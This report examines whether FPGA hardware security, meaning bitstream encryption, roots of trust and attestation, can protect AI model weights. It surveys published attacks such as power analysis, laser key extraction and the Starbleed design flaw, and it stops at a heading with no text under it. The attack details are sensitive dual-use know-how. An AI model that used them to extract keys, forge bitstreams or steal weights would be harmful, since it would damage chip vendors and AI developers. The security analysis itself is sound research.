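# Can tamper-resistant hardware protect AI model weights? What attacks on programmable chips show

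## What are FPGAs, hardware roots of trust and model weights, and where do they meet?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. FPGAs are used in spacecraft, cars, weapons and consumer electronics. For more than twenty years, their makers have built encryption and secret keys into them to stop rivals from copying customers' configuration files. Researchers have spent much of that time extracting those secrets and publishing their results.

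Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training that produced it. Chips that hold secret keys and decrypt data only internally are one way to protect weights from thieves, including employees and foreign intelligence services. FPGA makers have sold this kind of protection for years, so attacks on their products are useful evidence about how well it works.

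### A chip that starts out blank

An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of small logic blocks with programmable wiring between them. A typical block contains a lookup table, a tiny memory that stores one output for every combination of its inputs. A table with four inputs holds sixteen bits, and the values of those bits determine whether the block acts as an AND gate, computes one digit of a binary sum, or performs some other function. Switches in the wiring join thousands of blocks into larger circuits.

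Engineers usually describe the circuit they want in a specialised programming language, and software generates those bits from the description (Drimer, 2008, *Volatile FPGA design security*). The software translates the description into a list of components and connections, assigns each component a place on the particular chip and each wire a route, and encodes the result as a bitstream, the file that configures an FPGA to implement the circuit.

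Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off. AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, stores the loaded bitstream in latches on the chip, so the device needs a fresh load after every power cycle (*UltraScale Architecture Configuration*, 2023). Other FPGAs keep their configuration in flash memory or in antifuses, which are connections that a large current makes permanent. *A Survey on Security Features in Modern FPGAs* (Druyer, Torres and colleagues, 2015) found that the volatile type was by far the most widely sold. Makers could build it on manufacturing processes at least two to three generations ahead of those used for the alternatives, which gave denser and faster chips. The survey rated antifuse chips the most secure, but nobody can correct a flawed design once it has been programmed into one.

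Each time a volatile FPGA powers up, it loads its bitstream from a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and someone with a probe can record the bitstream in transit. A bitstream made for one FPGA works in any other of the same family and size, so a thief can duplicate a product without understanding how it works. Drimer considered this kind of cloning the most common weakness of volatile FPGAs and wrote that it requires a competent technician and a logic analyzer, a common laboratory instrument for recording digital signals.

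The designer also has to assume that the attacker has the device in hand. According to Drimer, the owner of a finished product could be an ordinary shopper or a government that has recovered equipment from a fallen reconnaissance aircraft. Druyer and colleagues add that whoever controls the power supply can trigger a reload at will.

### How a protected start-up works

Makers responded with two protections, encryption and authentication. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the bitstream, but an encrypted bitstream can still be altered on its way to the chip. Authentication lets the chip detect such changes, as well as bitstreams from unauthorised sources, but it does not hide the contents.

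AMD's UltraScale FPGAs support both, and the strictest option runs in this order:

1. The developer encrypts the bitstream with AES, the standard cipher, using a 256-bit key, and signs it with a private RSA key that stays with the developer. The encrypted file goes into the external memory chip.
2. At power-up the FPGA reads in the file, along with a signature and a public key. One-time fuses on the chip hold a hash, or short fingerprint, of the correct public key.
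3. The FPGA computes a digest of the data it has received and compares it with the one that the signature vouches for. If they differ, the chip either loads a backup file or blocks its configuration interface until a reset.
4. If they match, the decryption engine takes the AES key from storage on the chip and decrypts the bitstream.
5. The chip writes the result into its configuration latches, and the circuit starts.

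Developers can also omit the RSA signature and rely on AES-GCM, a mode of AES with built-in authentication that checks and decrypts data in the same operation, with the same secret key. In an application note on these chips, Xilinx (2023) recommends the RSA check to help protect the decryption engine itself from attacks, because the engine then handles only data that has already passed the check. With the RSA check, start-up can take up to three times as long, and the developer loses some features, such as reloading only part of the chip.

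AMD adds further restrictions to protect the AES key. The chip has no path for reading the key back out, the customer's circuit cannot use the decryption engine on other data, and entering the mode for loading a new key erases both the old key and the configuration. A 256-bit key has about 1.1 × 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to guess. The protection therefore depends entirely on the key staying secret, as Druyer and colleagues observe.

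Researchers have broken bitstream protection on chips from several makers. AMD says that encrypted designs "cannot be copied or reverse-engineered", but it concedes in its security overview that "no system is completely immune to attack", given enough time and money.

### Where the key lives

The key has to survive while the power is off. FPGA makers have three ways of arranging that, and each fails differently.

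Battery-backed memory holds the key in a small volatile store powered by a watch battery. The owner can replace or erase the key, so this storage suits a tamper response, which is a device's automatic reaction to a detected attack, usually erasing its keys. The key is lost if the store loses power, and Xilinx warns that many battery vendors do not specify operation at high temperatures or over long lifetimes.

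Fuses store the key without a battery. A large current burns in each bit permanently, so the key lasts as long as the chip. Because the bits are permanent, nobody can change the key after a leak or wipe it during an attack, which is why Xilinx rates fuses as less secure than battery-backed memory.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from the chip's own manufacturing flaws. No two chips are identical, even from the same wafer, and a circuit can measure the differences and turn them into a number. controlpaths' *FPGA Security Features*, an engineer's blog post, explains that AMD's version uses small variations in signal delay, while Microchip's uses the pattern in which memory cells settle when the power comes on. These measurements are noisy, so during a one-time enrolment the chip generates helper data that lets it rebuild the same number at every start despite changes in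 temperature, voltage and age. The chip uses that number to decrypt its working key, which it can store in encrypted form, so someone who reads the stored key out of a switched-off chip gets only the encrypted version.

UltraScale chips also offer a weaker form of key encryption, meant for use during manufacturing. A company can give its contract manufacturer an obfuscated key, which is the real key encrypted under a "family key" built into the silicon. This keeps the real key out of the manufacturer's records. But every UltraScale FPGA has the same family key, which AMD supplies to qualified customers on request, whereas a PUF gives each chip its own secret.

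Newer FPGAs have more of these protections. In a 2025 comparison of four of its product generations, AMD lists AES-256 encryption for all four, but public-key authentication and resistance to power analysis, which infers keys from a chip's power use, for only the two most recent. It lists storage of PUF-encrypted keys only for the newest, Spartan UltraScale+. An attack on a chip from 2010 is therefore evidence about what its makers knew to defend against at the time.

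### Roots of trust and attestation

The FPGA checks its bitstream using circuitry that nothing else checks. Engineers call that circuitry a hardware root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and identity and checks the first code or configuration it loads. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", and NIST's *Hardware root of trust* uses the words "inherently trusted". "Trusted" here means that the rest of the system relies on the root, whether or not it deserves to be relied on. If the root is faulty, every check built on it can pass and still be worthless.

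Servers use a root of trust for secure boot, a start-up in which each piece of software must pass a check before it runs. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes a sequence in which the root of trust verifies the digital signature on the first firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Each later stage must pass the same check, up to the core of the operating system. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* contrasts this with measured boot, in which the machine records a digest of each component in a protected place for later inspection but blocks nothing.

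Those records let a chip produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it is and what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the IETF, the internet standards body, calls the device an "attester" that produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" checks the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" acts on the result. For instance, a bank's computer might reject transactions from a machine that is not in a known good state.

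For model weights, the relying party could be a server that holds the decryption key and releases it only to a chip whose attestation it accepts. This works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, because anyone who copied that key could sign an equally convincing statement for any machine they chose.

### Why weights cannot stay encrypted

When a model isn't running, it is a file that its owner can encrypt on disk and in transit with AES, the same cipher that protects bitstreams. To produce each piece of text, a language model multiplies long lists of numbers by its weights, layer after layer. This happens in an AI accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that is built for the arithmetic of AI models. The accelerator's circuits need the unencrypted values, so something has to decrypt the weights before they reach the multipliers, and the safest place to do that is inside the accelerator.

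Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but they are slow. The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that TEEs have far less overhead than cryptographic approaches. The paper presents a secure database accelerator built on an FPGA, and the steps it describes would suit model weights equally well. The customer first obtains an attestation from the accelerator and then sends it a secret key. A gateway at the edge of the protected region decrypts incoming data and encrypts outgoing data, so the data is unencrypted inside the region.

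The readable copy is also large. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than the processor's own silicon can hold. Accelerators keep such data in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Guo and colleagues give its capacity as 16 to 256 gigabytes, so a model of that size would need several accelerators. The connections between memory and processor run through the sealed package instead of along exposed copper on the circuit board, so they are very hard to probe.

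Physical shielding alone is not enough, though. Guo and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that an attacker could recover sensitive results from a protected GPU indirectly, through the ordinary processor that directs it. Confidential computing, the commercial version of this protection for GPUs, has also been subject to attacks, which are described later.

An FPGA decrypts its bitstream once per start-up and then holds the configuration in its latches, while an accelerator reads its weights repeatedly for as long as the model is in service.

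### What FPGAs do in AI servers

In a few servers, the FPGA is itself the AI accelerator. Positron, a US start-up founded in 2023, sells Atlas, a server that runs language models this way. An early version contained eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. The company said in a 2025 announcement on Business Wire that one server can run models with up to half a trillion parameters, as weights are usually called.

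On such a machine, the FPGA's security directly affects the security of the weights. Bitstream encryption alone would not protect them, because the bitstream describes the circuit and the weights are data that the circuit processes. Converge Digest reports that Positron's next system will use a custom chip instead of an FPGA.

Other FPGAs sit beside the accelerators and control the server. Lattice's *Closing the Secure Control Gap in AI Datacenters with FPGAs* (2026) promotes them as companion chips that monitor hundreds of sensors at once, respond within microseconds and act as a hardware root of trust. The article is marketing from a company that makes such chips, and it identifies no customer. Still, the technical case is plausible. Lattice (2026) describes its control FPGAs as the first components to turn on and the last to turn off, and a chip that starts before everything else is well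 placed to check what starts after it. Lattice (2025) names two products for this job on servers, the Mach-NX and the MachXO3D.

In NVIDIA's documents, by contrast, the FPGA is one of the parts being checked. The GB200 NVL switch system carries data between GPUs in one of the company's large AI machines. On its switch tray, NVIDIA pairs an FPGA with an external root of trust, which signs a digest of the "FPGA Bitstream" for anyone entitled to request it. Other roots of trust do the same for the management controller, the main processor's start-up code and the switch chips. NVIDIA's general description of attestation, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, allows a root of trust to be inside or outside a device. The GPU tray in an earlier machine has a similar pairing, since the firmware list in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*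 includes both an FPGA and an external root of trust.

An attacker's gain depends on which of these jobs the FPGA has. A control FPGA does not hold the weights, so its secrets alone would not reveal them. If the FPGA is the server's root of trust, a compromise could let altered firmware start and pass as genuine, and that firmware might then reach the weights. If the FPGA is itself being checked, as on NVIDIA's tray, a changed bitstream should show up in the signed digest, provided the root of trust next to it is sound.

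### Protection that does not depend on the model

All of these mechanisms are "non-learned", meaning they do not depend on how the model was trained or how it behaves. A signature check works the same way on a frontier model as on a spreadsheet. By contrast, a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, so someone with a copy of them can train it away. Non-learned protections avoid that weakness because they aim to stop anyone from getting a copy in the first place. However, a fuse or a decryption engine cannot control what an authorised user does with the model's answers. Its strength also depends on physics and engineering, and it can be attacked with the same laboratory methods as any other chip.

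FPGA research has been applying those methods for a long time. If an AI server contains an FPGA, the findings may apply to it directly. GPUs and TPUs have different designs, but Guo and colleagues list hardware roots of trust and secure boot as long-standing features of accelerators in general, so they share at least some security features with FPGAs. An attack on an FPGA may reveal a good deal about GPUs if it worked because chips draw power when they compute, but possibly nothing if it exploited one manufacturer's design error. The question is which lessons from the attacks on FPGAs apply to protecting weights.

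## Can an FPGA's secrets be read by measuring the chip from outside?

Measurements from outside the chip can reveal the secrets of many FPGAs. Researchers have recovered complete bitstream keys from at least seven FPGA families by measuring power use or radio emissions while the chips decrypted their configurations. They read a key from another family with a laser while the chip was switched off. On AMD's 7-Series, the generation before UltraScale, they have also read the decrypted configuration directly, without recovering the key. Nearly all of this work required physical access to the device. The equipment ranged from an ordinary oscilloscope to the infrared microscopes that chip makers use to find faults.

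### Why power use depends on the key

AES and triple DES, an older cipher used in some early FPGAs, have no known mathematical weakness that would let someone decrypt a bitstream without the key. An attacker can instead use a side channel, which is a physical trace of computation, such as power use, radio emission or reflected light, that reveals data.

Ordinary digital circuits draw most of their current when bits change. Suppose a four-bit register holds 0110. If the next value is 0101, two bits change. If it is 1001, all four change, and the chip draws slightly more current at that instant. Inside a decryption engine, the register values depend on both the incoming data and the key, so the current depends on the key as well. The changing current also produces a weak electromagnetic field, which a small probe held near the chip can pick up. The current drawn by AI accelerators also depends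 on the data they process, and a later section covers attacks on them.

Anyone with access to the circuit board can record the encrypted bitstream as it enters the chip, which leaves the key as the only unknown. The attacker guesses a small piece of the key, calculates how many bits would change for each block of data if the guess were right, and compares those predictions with the chip's measured power use. The two rise and fall together only if the guess is right. Paul Kocher, who published the technique with two colleagues in 1999, compared it to listening to the tumblers of a safe, according to Route Fifty's *Team cracks chips used in military, aerospace systems* (2011).

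The attack is practical because it recovers the key in small pieces. A 168-bit triple-DES key has about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰ possible values, far too many to try, but a six-bit piece has only 64. An attacker who can confirm each piece separately needs roughly 2,000 guesses for the whole key.

A single measurement is almost worthless, though. The few bits that the attacker is trying to predict account for a tiny share of the chip's current, and everything else on the chip adds noise. Over many measurements with different data, the noise tends to cancel out and the effect of the key remains. How many the attacker needs depends on the correlation, written ρ, between the predictions for the right guess and the measured power. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Hettwer, Leger and colleagues (2021), in *Side-Channel Analysis of the Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ Encryption Engine*,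 use a standard rule of thumb for the number of measurements, N, when the correlation is weak:

N ≈ 28 / ρ²

A correlation of 0.1 calls for about 2,800 measurements. Halving the correlation to 0.05 quadruples the number, to about 11,200.

An observer can measure many decryptions each time an FPGA starts up. The bitstream is long, the engine decrypts it in short blocks, and on older chips every block uses the same key. The Xilinx Virtex-II Pro, an early target, had a configuration of 560,700 bytes and a cipher that handled eight bytes at a time, so each start-up gave an observer about 70,000 separate decryptions to measure.

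### From Virtex-II to the 7-Series

That chip was the first to be publicly broken. In *On the Vulnerability of FPGA Bitstream Encryption against Power Analysis Attacks*, Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues (2011) recovered all three of its triple-DES keys from measurements of one power-up, for which a low-cost oscilloscope would be enough. They needed at least 25,000 of the 70,000 available decryptions and about three minutes of computing on a desktop PC. In a version of the paper titled *Read The Free Bitstream*, they estimated that the whole attack would take less than an hour for someone with physical access, a basic measurement laboratory and knowledge of the method.

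Moradi and colleagues report that Xilinx had claimed this encryption could withstand most attacks by well-funded intelligence agencies. They found no countermeasures against side-channel analysis in it. Xilinx had also presented the battery that preserved the key as an extra safeguard, but it made no difference because the attacker could leave it connected.

The next two generations, the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5, used AES with a 256-bit key. Moradi, Kasper and Paar extracted keys from both, again from a single power-up, in *Black-Box Side-Channel Attacks Highlight the Importance of Countermeasures* (2012). The design of the AES engine forced them to guess 32 bits at a time, with about 4.3 billion candidates for each piece, so they ran the search on four graphics processors. A later paper from the same group reports that the attack took 60,000 measurements and 4.5 hours of computing. The Register's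 *Military chip crypto cracked with power-analysis probe* (2011) had reported six hours for the Virtex-4 and nine for the Virtex-5. The difference hardly matters for security, since all three times are under ten hours.

The Register also reported that manufacturers normally put the same key in every FPGA of a mass-produced product, so an attacker who extracts the key from one unit can decrypt the configuration of all of them. Makers of bank cards and pay-TV cards were already building in defences against power analysis, but FPGA makers had not thought them necessary.

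Altera, then the second-largest FPGA maker, had kept its encryption scheme secret. In *Security Analysis of the Bitstream Encryption Scheme of Altera FPGAs* (2013), Moradi, Oswald and colleagues worked out the scheme from Altera's design software. They then recovered the full 128-bit key of a Stratix II from 30,000 measurements, which took less than three hours to collect. Keeping the scheme secret had added a step to the attack but did not prevent it. Storing the key permanently on the chip instead of in battery-backed memory did not help either, because the decryption engine has to use the key wherever it is stored. Swierczynski, Moradi and colleagues later extended the evaluation to the Stratix III in *Physical security evaluation of the bitstream encryption mechanism*.

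In *Improved Side-Channel Analysis Attacks on Xilinx Bitstream Encryption*, Moradi and Schneider (2016) reduced the computation the attack needed and made it easier to carry out on a real product. They measured electromagnetic emissions instead of power, so they no longer had to modify the circuit board. They also fed the chips data they chose instead of waiting for a genuine bitstream. That let them guess eight bits at a time, with 256 candidates for each piece, so they could use an ordinary workstation instead of the graphics processors.

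They recovered full keys from four families, including two from the 7-Series, which Xilinx was still selling. The newest and hardest target, an Artix-7, required 1.6 million measurements, which took about a day to collect and another day and a half to process.

The 7-Series did have authentication, but it came too late to help. The chip checked for tampering only after decrypting the entire bitstream, so the decryption engine had already processed whatever data the attacker sent. The bitstream also carried the authentication key inside its encrypted part, so anyone who recovered the AES key could get the authentication key too.

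Packaging affected the difficulty of the attack at least as much as transistor size. Moradi and Schneider found that the attack generally got harder as transistors shrank from 65 to 28 nanometres, but the 45-nanometre Spartan-6 needed only a twentieth as many measurements as the older 65-nanometre Virtex-5. The Spartan-6 was packaged with its metal layers facing up towards the probe, while the Virtex-5 sat face down behind a thick layer of silicon.

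Researchers disagree somewhat about how demanding these attacks are. The Bochum group described its first attacks as requiring modest or moderate effort. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) says that side-channel analysis and probing "require sophisticated equipment and considerable technical expertise", unlike the design flaw it reports, which a later section covers. These descriptions can both be true. The instruments for power analysis are cheap, but someone has to work out how an undocumented decryption engine behaves before the measurements are useful, and later attackers have less to work out once the findings are published.

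### What the newer defences stop

Xilinx responded in its next products. The Zynq UltraScale+, which combines an FPGA with conventional processors, has two new defences aimed at this kind of attack.

The first is to authenticate before decrypting, with the optional RSA check described earlier. An attacker can then no longer choose what the engine processes, which rules out Moradi and Schneider's method. However, the check doesn't stop someone from measuring the chip as it decrypts a genuine bitstream. It also protects only customers who turn it on and accept the slower start-up.

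The second defence is key rolling, which limits how much data the chip decrypts under one key. The developer's software splits the bitstream into short chunks and encrypts each with its own key. The chip stores only the first key, and each decrypted chunk contains the key for the next. If a full attack needs thousands of different blocks under the same key and a chunk has only a few dozen, the attacker runs out of data. Restarting the chip doesn't produce new blocks, but it lets the attacker measure the same ones again and average out some of the noise.

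Xilinx left the chunk length to the customer and did not publish a safe value. Hettwer and colleagues, most of them at the engineering company Bosch, tried to find one. They placed an electromagnetic probe beside the 16-nanometre chip, averaged 250 recordings for each measurement, and trained neural networks on 200,000 recordings made with known keys. They assumed the attacker would see at most 256 consecutive decryptions under one key, of which 190 were usable.

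The researchers did not recover the full key. They recovered one of its 32 bytes with fewer than 50 decryptions, and an attacker with four bitstreams encrypted under the same key could get information about seven more. Even an attacker who knew all eight bytes exactly would face about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities for the rest. The attack stalled at its third stage, where the correlation was 0.165. By the rule of thumb above, that stage needs about 1,000 decryptions, and the researchers had 190.

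This is the best evidence in the series that a defence worked, but the protection depends on how many blocks are encrypted under each key. Hettwer and colleagues believed future work could recover the whole key within 256 decryptions, and recommended 20 to 30 blocks per key. That makes the bitstream 20 to 30 percent larger and start-up 15 to 25 percent slower. Five blocks per key would be safer but would increase start-up time by more than 400 percent. Their test favoured the attacker in one respect, because they trained and attacked on the same chip. A real attacker would have to train on a different chip, whose power use would differ slightly.

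For comparison, their unencrypted bitstream was about 26.5 megabytes, or roughly 1.7 million AES blocks. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights would fill about 31 billion blocks. Anyone who encrypts weights this way needs far more key changes or an AES engine that leaks less.

A decryption engine can be made to leak less, for example by masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the current no longer follows the real data. The AES core that Hettwer and colleagues tested had no masking, so its only protection was the rules on what data it would accept and for how long. On some older chips, customers can build their own hardened decryption engine from the FPGA's programmable logic. But a hardened engine protects the key only while using it. It doesn't protect the key in storage beforehand or the decrypted data that travels across the chip afterwards.

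The table lists the power and electromagnetic results. The 2016 paper's totals cover all eight sets of measurements needed to recover a full key.

| Device | Year | Measurements | Recovered | Time reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtex-II Pro | 2011 | 25,000, from one power-up | Full triple-DES key | 3 minutes of computing | Moradi and colleagues |
| Virtex-4 and Virtex-5 | 2012 | 60,000, from one power-up | Full 256-bit key | 4.5 to 9 hours of computing | Moradi and colleagues |
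| Stratix II | 2013 | 30,000 | Full 128-bit key | Under 3 hours of measuring | Moradi and colleagues |
| Spartan-6 | 2016 | 16,000 | Full 256-bit key | Under an hour | Moradi and Schneider |
| Virtex-5 | 2016 | 320,000 | Full 256-bit key | Not given | Moradi and Schneider |
| Kintex-7 | 2016 | 960,000 | Full 256-bit key | Not given | Moradi and Schneider |
| Artix-7 | 2016 | 1.6 million | Full 256-bit key | About 2.5 days in total | Moradi and Schneider |
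| Zynq UltraScale+ | 2021 | 190 usable decryptions per key | Information about 8 of 32 key bytes | Up to 29 hours of training per network design | Hettwer and colleagues |

### How infrared light reads a chip through its back

Power analysis measures the combined activity of the whole chip, so an attacker has to use statistics to isolate one part, whereas optical methods let the attacker observe that part directly.

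Silicon is opaque to visible light but largely transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre. Layers of metal wiring cover the front of a modern chip, so engineers looking for faults shine an infrared laser through the back. The beam reaches the transistors and reflects off the structures around them. The electric field in a working transistor slightly changes the reflected light, so a detector can follow the voltage at one point on the chip without touching it.

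The change is tiny, around 100 parts per million according to *No Place to Hide* by Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, so the operator usually has to make the chip repeat the same operation many times and average the results. Power analysis also needs repetition, but for a different reason, and it requires data that varies, while an optical attacker wants the same data each time.

In that paper, they applied the method to a 60-nanometre FPGA carrying a key-generation circuit they had built. The circuit used a PUF, so it kept no readable key in permanent storage. They could still read the key with the laser while the circuit held it in its registers.

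Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, then attacked a commercial product's own encryption. They read the decrypted bitstream out of a 28-nanometre FPGA, which Pretterhofer (2021), in *Bitstream Encryption Vulnerabilities*, identifies as a Xilinx Kintex-7. They did not have to thin or polish the silicon. They started without knowledge of the hardware design and completed the analysis in less than ten working days. Pretterhofer reports that acquiring the plaintext itself took 43 minutes.

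Tajik and colleagues read the data after the chip had decrypted it, so they did not need the key, and neither better key storage nor a stronger cipher would have stopped them. The chip's small transistors did not hide the data either, even though the microscope could only resolve details of about one micrometre, some 35 times the 28-nanometre figure that names the manufacturing process.

### A key in a chip that is switched off

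UltraScale chips can defend against this kind of repetition by counting how often someone restarts them and erasing the battery-backed key after too many attempts. This makes both power analysis and optical probing much harder, but it works only while the chip has power.

*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, by Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, showed in 2018 that an infrared laser can be used to read the AES key stored in a 20-nanometre UltraScale FPGA. Everything was switched off except the battery supply to the key memory. As the laser scanned the memory, it warmed the transistors one after another and slightly changed the current drawn from that supply. The pattern of changes depended on whether a cell stored a 0 or a 1. One scan revealed all 256 bits of the key, and in the team's tests, software read seven keys without an error.

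The researchers took about seven hours to find the memory and learn to interpret it, after which they could extract a key in under 15 minutes. They expected an attacker to rent the laser microscope from a failure-analysis laboratory or a university. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) cites a price of around $100,000 for a cheaper version of such a setup. Krachenfels and colleagues also automated much of the expert work by training neural networks on images from one device to predict secrets in others of the same type, without a map of the chip. Their three targets included the key memory of a 20-nanometre FPGA.

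Xilinx rates battery-backed memory above fuses because the owner can erase it. Erasure can protect against an attacker who triggers an alarm, but this attack triggers none. The memory's large cells may also have helped the attacker. Lohrke and colleagues measured them at about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, roughly ten times as wide as they expected for a 20-nanometre chip, and suspected that the designers had made them large for reliability and long battery life.

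Customers can limit the damage by using the "family key" option, which stores the key in encrypted form. The laser then reveals only the encrypted key, which a thief cannot use to decrypt the bitstream. But every UltraScale chip has the same family key, so a thief could still copy the encrypted key and the encrypted bitstream to another UltraScale FPGA, and the design would work there. Designers can counter this by tying the design to one chip's serial number.

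Lohrke and colleagues reported their findings to Xilinx in December 2017. They also proposed a low-cost protective circuit that works even when the FPGA is off, and successfully tested a prototype. Adding such a circuit requires new silicon, so it can't protect chips already sold.

### When an error check exposes the configuration

Two reports from 2026 returned to the 7-Series and to data that the chip had already decrypted.

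Radiation can occasionally flip bits in the memory that holds an FPGA's configuration. For safety-critical equipment, the 7-Series has a feature called Readback CRC, which repeatedly reads this memory and checks it for errors. Because the memory holds the decrypted configuration, each pass moves the plaintext across the chip again. An optical attacker needs this repetition and would otherwise have to arrange it.

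In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic with contactless optical probing and reconstructed the full netlist, the list of components and connections that makes up the design. Limiting the number of restarts would not address the problem, because the chip repeats the reading by itself while it runs.

The attack cannot recover data that changes while the circuit is operating, because the error check skips it. Leakback CRC would expose the design and any fixed secrets built into it, but it normally would not recover model weights, because an FPGA-based AI server handles them as data and not as part of its configuration.

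AMD published a security bulletin on the weakness, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, on February 10, 2026. In it, AMD thanks seven people for reporting the weakness, including David Oswald. None of the seven is among *Leakback CRC*'s six authors. The names suggest two teams, but neither the bulletin nor the *Leakback CRC* abstract mentions the other team's work, so it is not established whether they found the weakness independently. Oswald wrote the 2013 Altera paper with Christof Paar, who also co-wrote *Leakback CRC*, but that is no evidence that they were in contact about this discovery.

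A second bulletin, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), followed on September 2. It credits Antonio Saavedra, who is also a *Leakback CRC* author. The internal configuration access port lets a running FPGA rewrite part of its own circuit. Saavedra showed on an Artix-7 that optical probing could recover the plaintext of a partial bitstream as it crossed this port.

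A customer who distrusts the 7-Series' built-in decryption can build a hardened engine in the programmable logic, but the decrypted result then has to pass through the port to configure the chip. An attacker can read it there even if the engine leaks nothing. AMD believes that, in principle, other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 devices used in this way are also exposed.

### AMD's answer on physical possession

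AMD offers no fix for the chips in either bulletin. In February, it described the attack as "outside of the threat model for AMD 7-series FPGAs" and advised customers to keep systems closed except for authorised maintenance. A threat model specifies which attackers, with what access and resources, a protection is meant to withstand. In September, AMD went further and told customers to treat "physical possession of the device as out-of-scope for bitstream-confidentiality guarantees".

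This position is defensible. The attacker needs failure-analysis equipment and access to the bare back of the chip, and no bitstream format can stop light from passing through silicon. Telling customers which attacks the protection doesn't cover is also more useful than letting them assume it covers them all.

But leaving out attackers who physically possess the chip is a large exclusion for a feature meant to protect products after sale. The owner of a finished product, as Drimer describes one, may be a shopper or a government with a captured aircraft, and either has the chip in hand. So does a competitor who buys one unit to copy it. The encryption still guards against someone who intercepts a bitstream during an update or copies it from a file server, but the customer has to rely on other protections against someone holding the chip.

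For deployments at higher risk of physical attack, AMD suggests tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, as well as coatings that make the silicon harder to reach. This report later discusses whether such barriers can detect a skilled attacker in time.

The exclusion is easier to accept in a data centre than in a consumer product. The operator keeps the chips behind locked doors, and an optical attack requires putting the bare chip under a laser microscope for hours or days, which is much easier with a stolen or discarded board than with one in service. Power and electromagnetic measurements require only a probe, an oscilloscope and access to the machine while it starts, so locked doors give little protection against an attacker who is allowed inside.

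### Leakage between users of a shared FPGA

One kind of measurement needs no physical access. Amazon, Alibaba and Microsoft offer FPGAs through their cloud services, and researchers have studied letting several customers load circuits into separate regions of the same chip. The regions have no logical connection, but they share a power supply. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage supplied to the others dips slightly.

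That shared supply can act as a side channel. A circuit that senses small changes in voltage can pick up a trace of what a neighbouring circuit is computing. This circuit replaces the oscilloscope, so the attacker can take measurements remotely. The statistical analysis works as before, so the attacker still needs many measurements. But the target is now whatever data the neighbouring circuit is processing at the time, which could include a key or, in principle, part of a model.

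The same coupling allows interference. *FLARE* (Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) used one user's circuit on a shared FPGA to disturb the voltage while another user's bitstream was loading. This changed where the bitstream was written, so that it overwrote other users' circuits. The disturbance lasted only microseconds, which makes it hard to detect. The attack confirms that one user can disrupt another's circuits through the power supply alone, though it stole no data and ran on a small development board rather than in a commercial cloud.

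Enclosures, coatings and locked doors do not stop an attacker who is a customer of the cloud service. The cloud operator can monitor the supply voltage or screen the circuits that customers upload, but Chaudhuri and colleagues cite earlier work that got past such screening at Amazon. Giving each customer a whole chip removes the most direct path of attack. A company that runs its own model on FPGAs it shares with nobody is not exposed to attacks from another customer on the same chip.

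## What happens when the flaw is in the chip's design?

A design flaw can let an attacker bypass an FPGA's encryption or signature check without a laser or an oscilloscope, and in some cases over a network. If the flaw is in the chip's permanent circuitry, no update can remove it from chips already sold. Researchers have found such flaws in AMD's 7-Series and in both generations that followed it. They have also defeated an FPGA that Cisco used to protect the start-up of its routers. This is the closest published case to an attack on programmable logic protecting an AI server.

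### Starbleed: a chip that decrypts for the attacker

A bitstream contains the description of a circuit and commands for the configuration engine, the fixed circuitry that loads the design into the chip. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar showed that the 7-Series engine decrypted and carried out encrypted commands as they arrived. It checked for tampering only at the end of the file, when it should have checked first.

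That order mattered more because attackers could usefully change an encrypted command without knowing the key. The 7-Series used AES in cipher block chaining mode, in which changing the encrypted data at one point predictably changes the decrypted data just after it. The researchers altered a command so that the chip put a small piece of the decrypted design in a register that outsiders could read. The chip then detected the tampering and reset itself, but the register kept its contents through the reset because a backup feature needed them.

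The researchers called this attack Starbleed. It never reveals the AES key, because the chip does all the decrypting. Each round yields 32 bits and took 7.9 milliseconds in their set-up. The bitstream of the Kintex-7 they tested has about 53.5 million bits, or 1.67 million 32-bit pieces, and they estimated that recovering all of it would take 3 hours and 42 minutes. Their estimates for other 7-Series chips ranged from 18 minutes for a small Spartan-7 to more than 26 hours for a large Virtex-7.

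The flaw also let attackers forge bitstreams. Someone who can make the chip decrypt any data they choose can work backwards to produce encrypted data that decrypts to whatever they want. The authentication key didn't prevent this, because it was in the encrypted part of the bitstream, which the attacker could read. An attacker could therefore write a new design, or add a hidden function to the existing one, and the chip would accept it as genuine. Forging a whole bitstream took as long as reading one, and a small alteration took less time.

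In a conference talk on *Starbleed*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) summed up the first mistake as "use before validate" and the second as "key dependency".

### What Starbleed required

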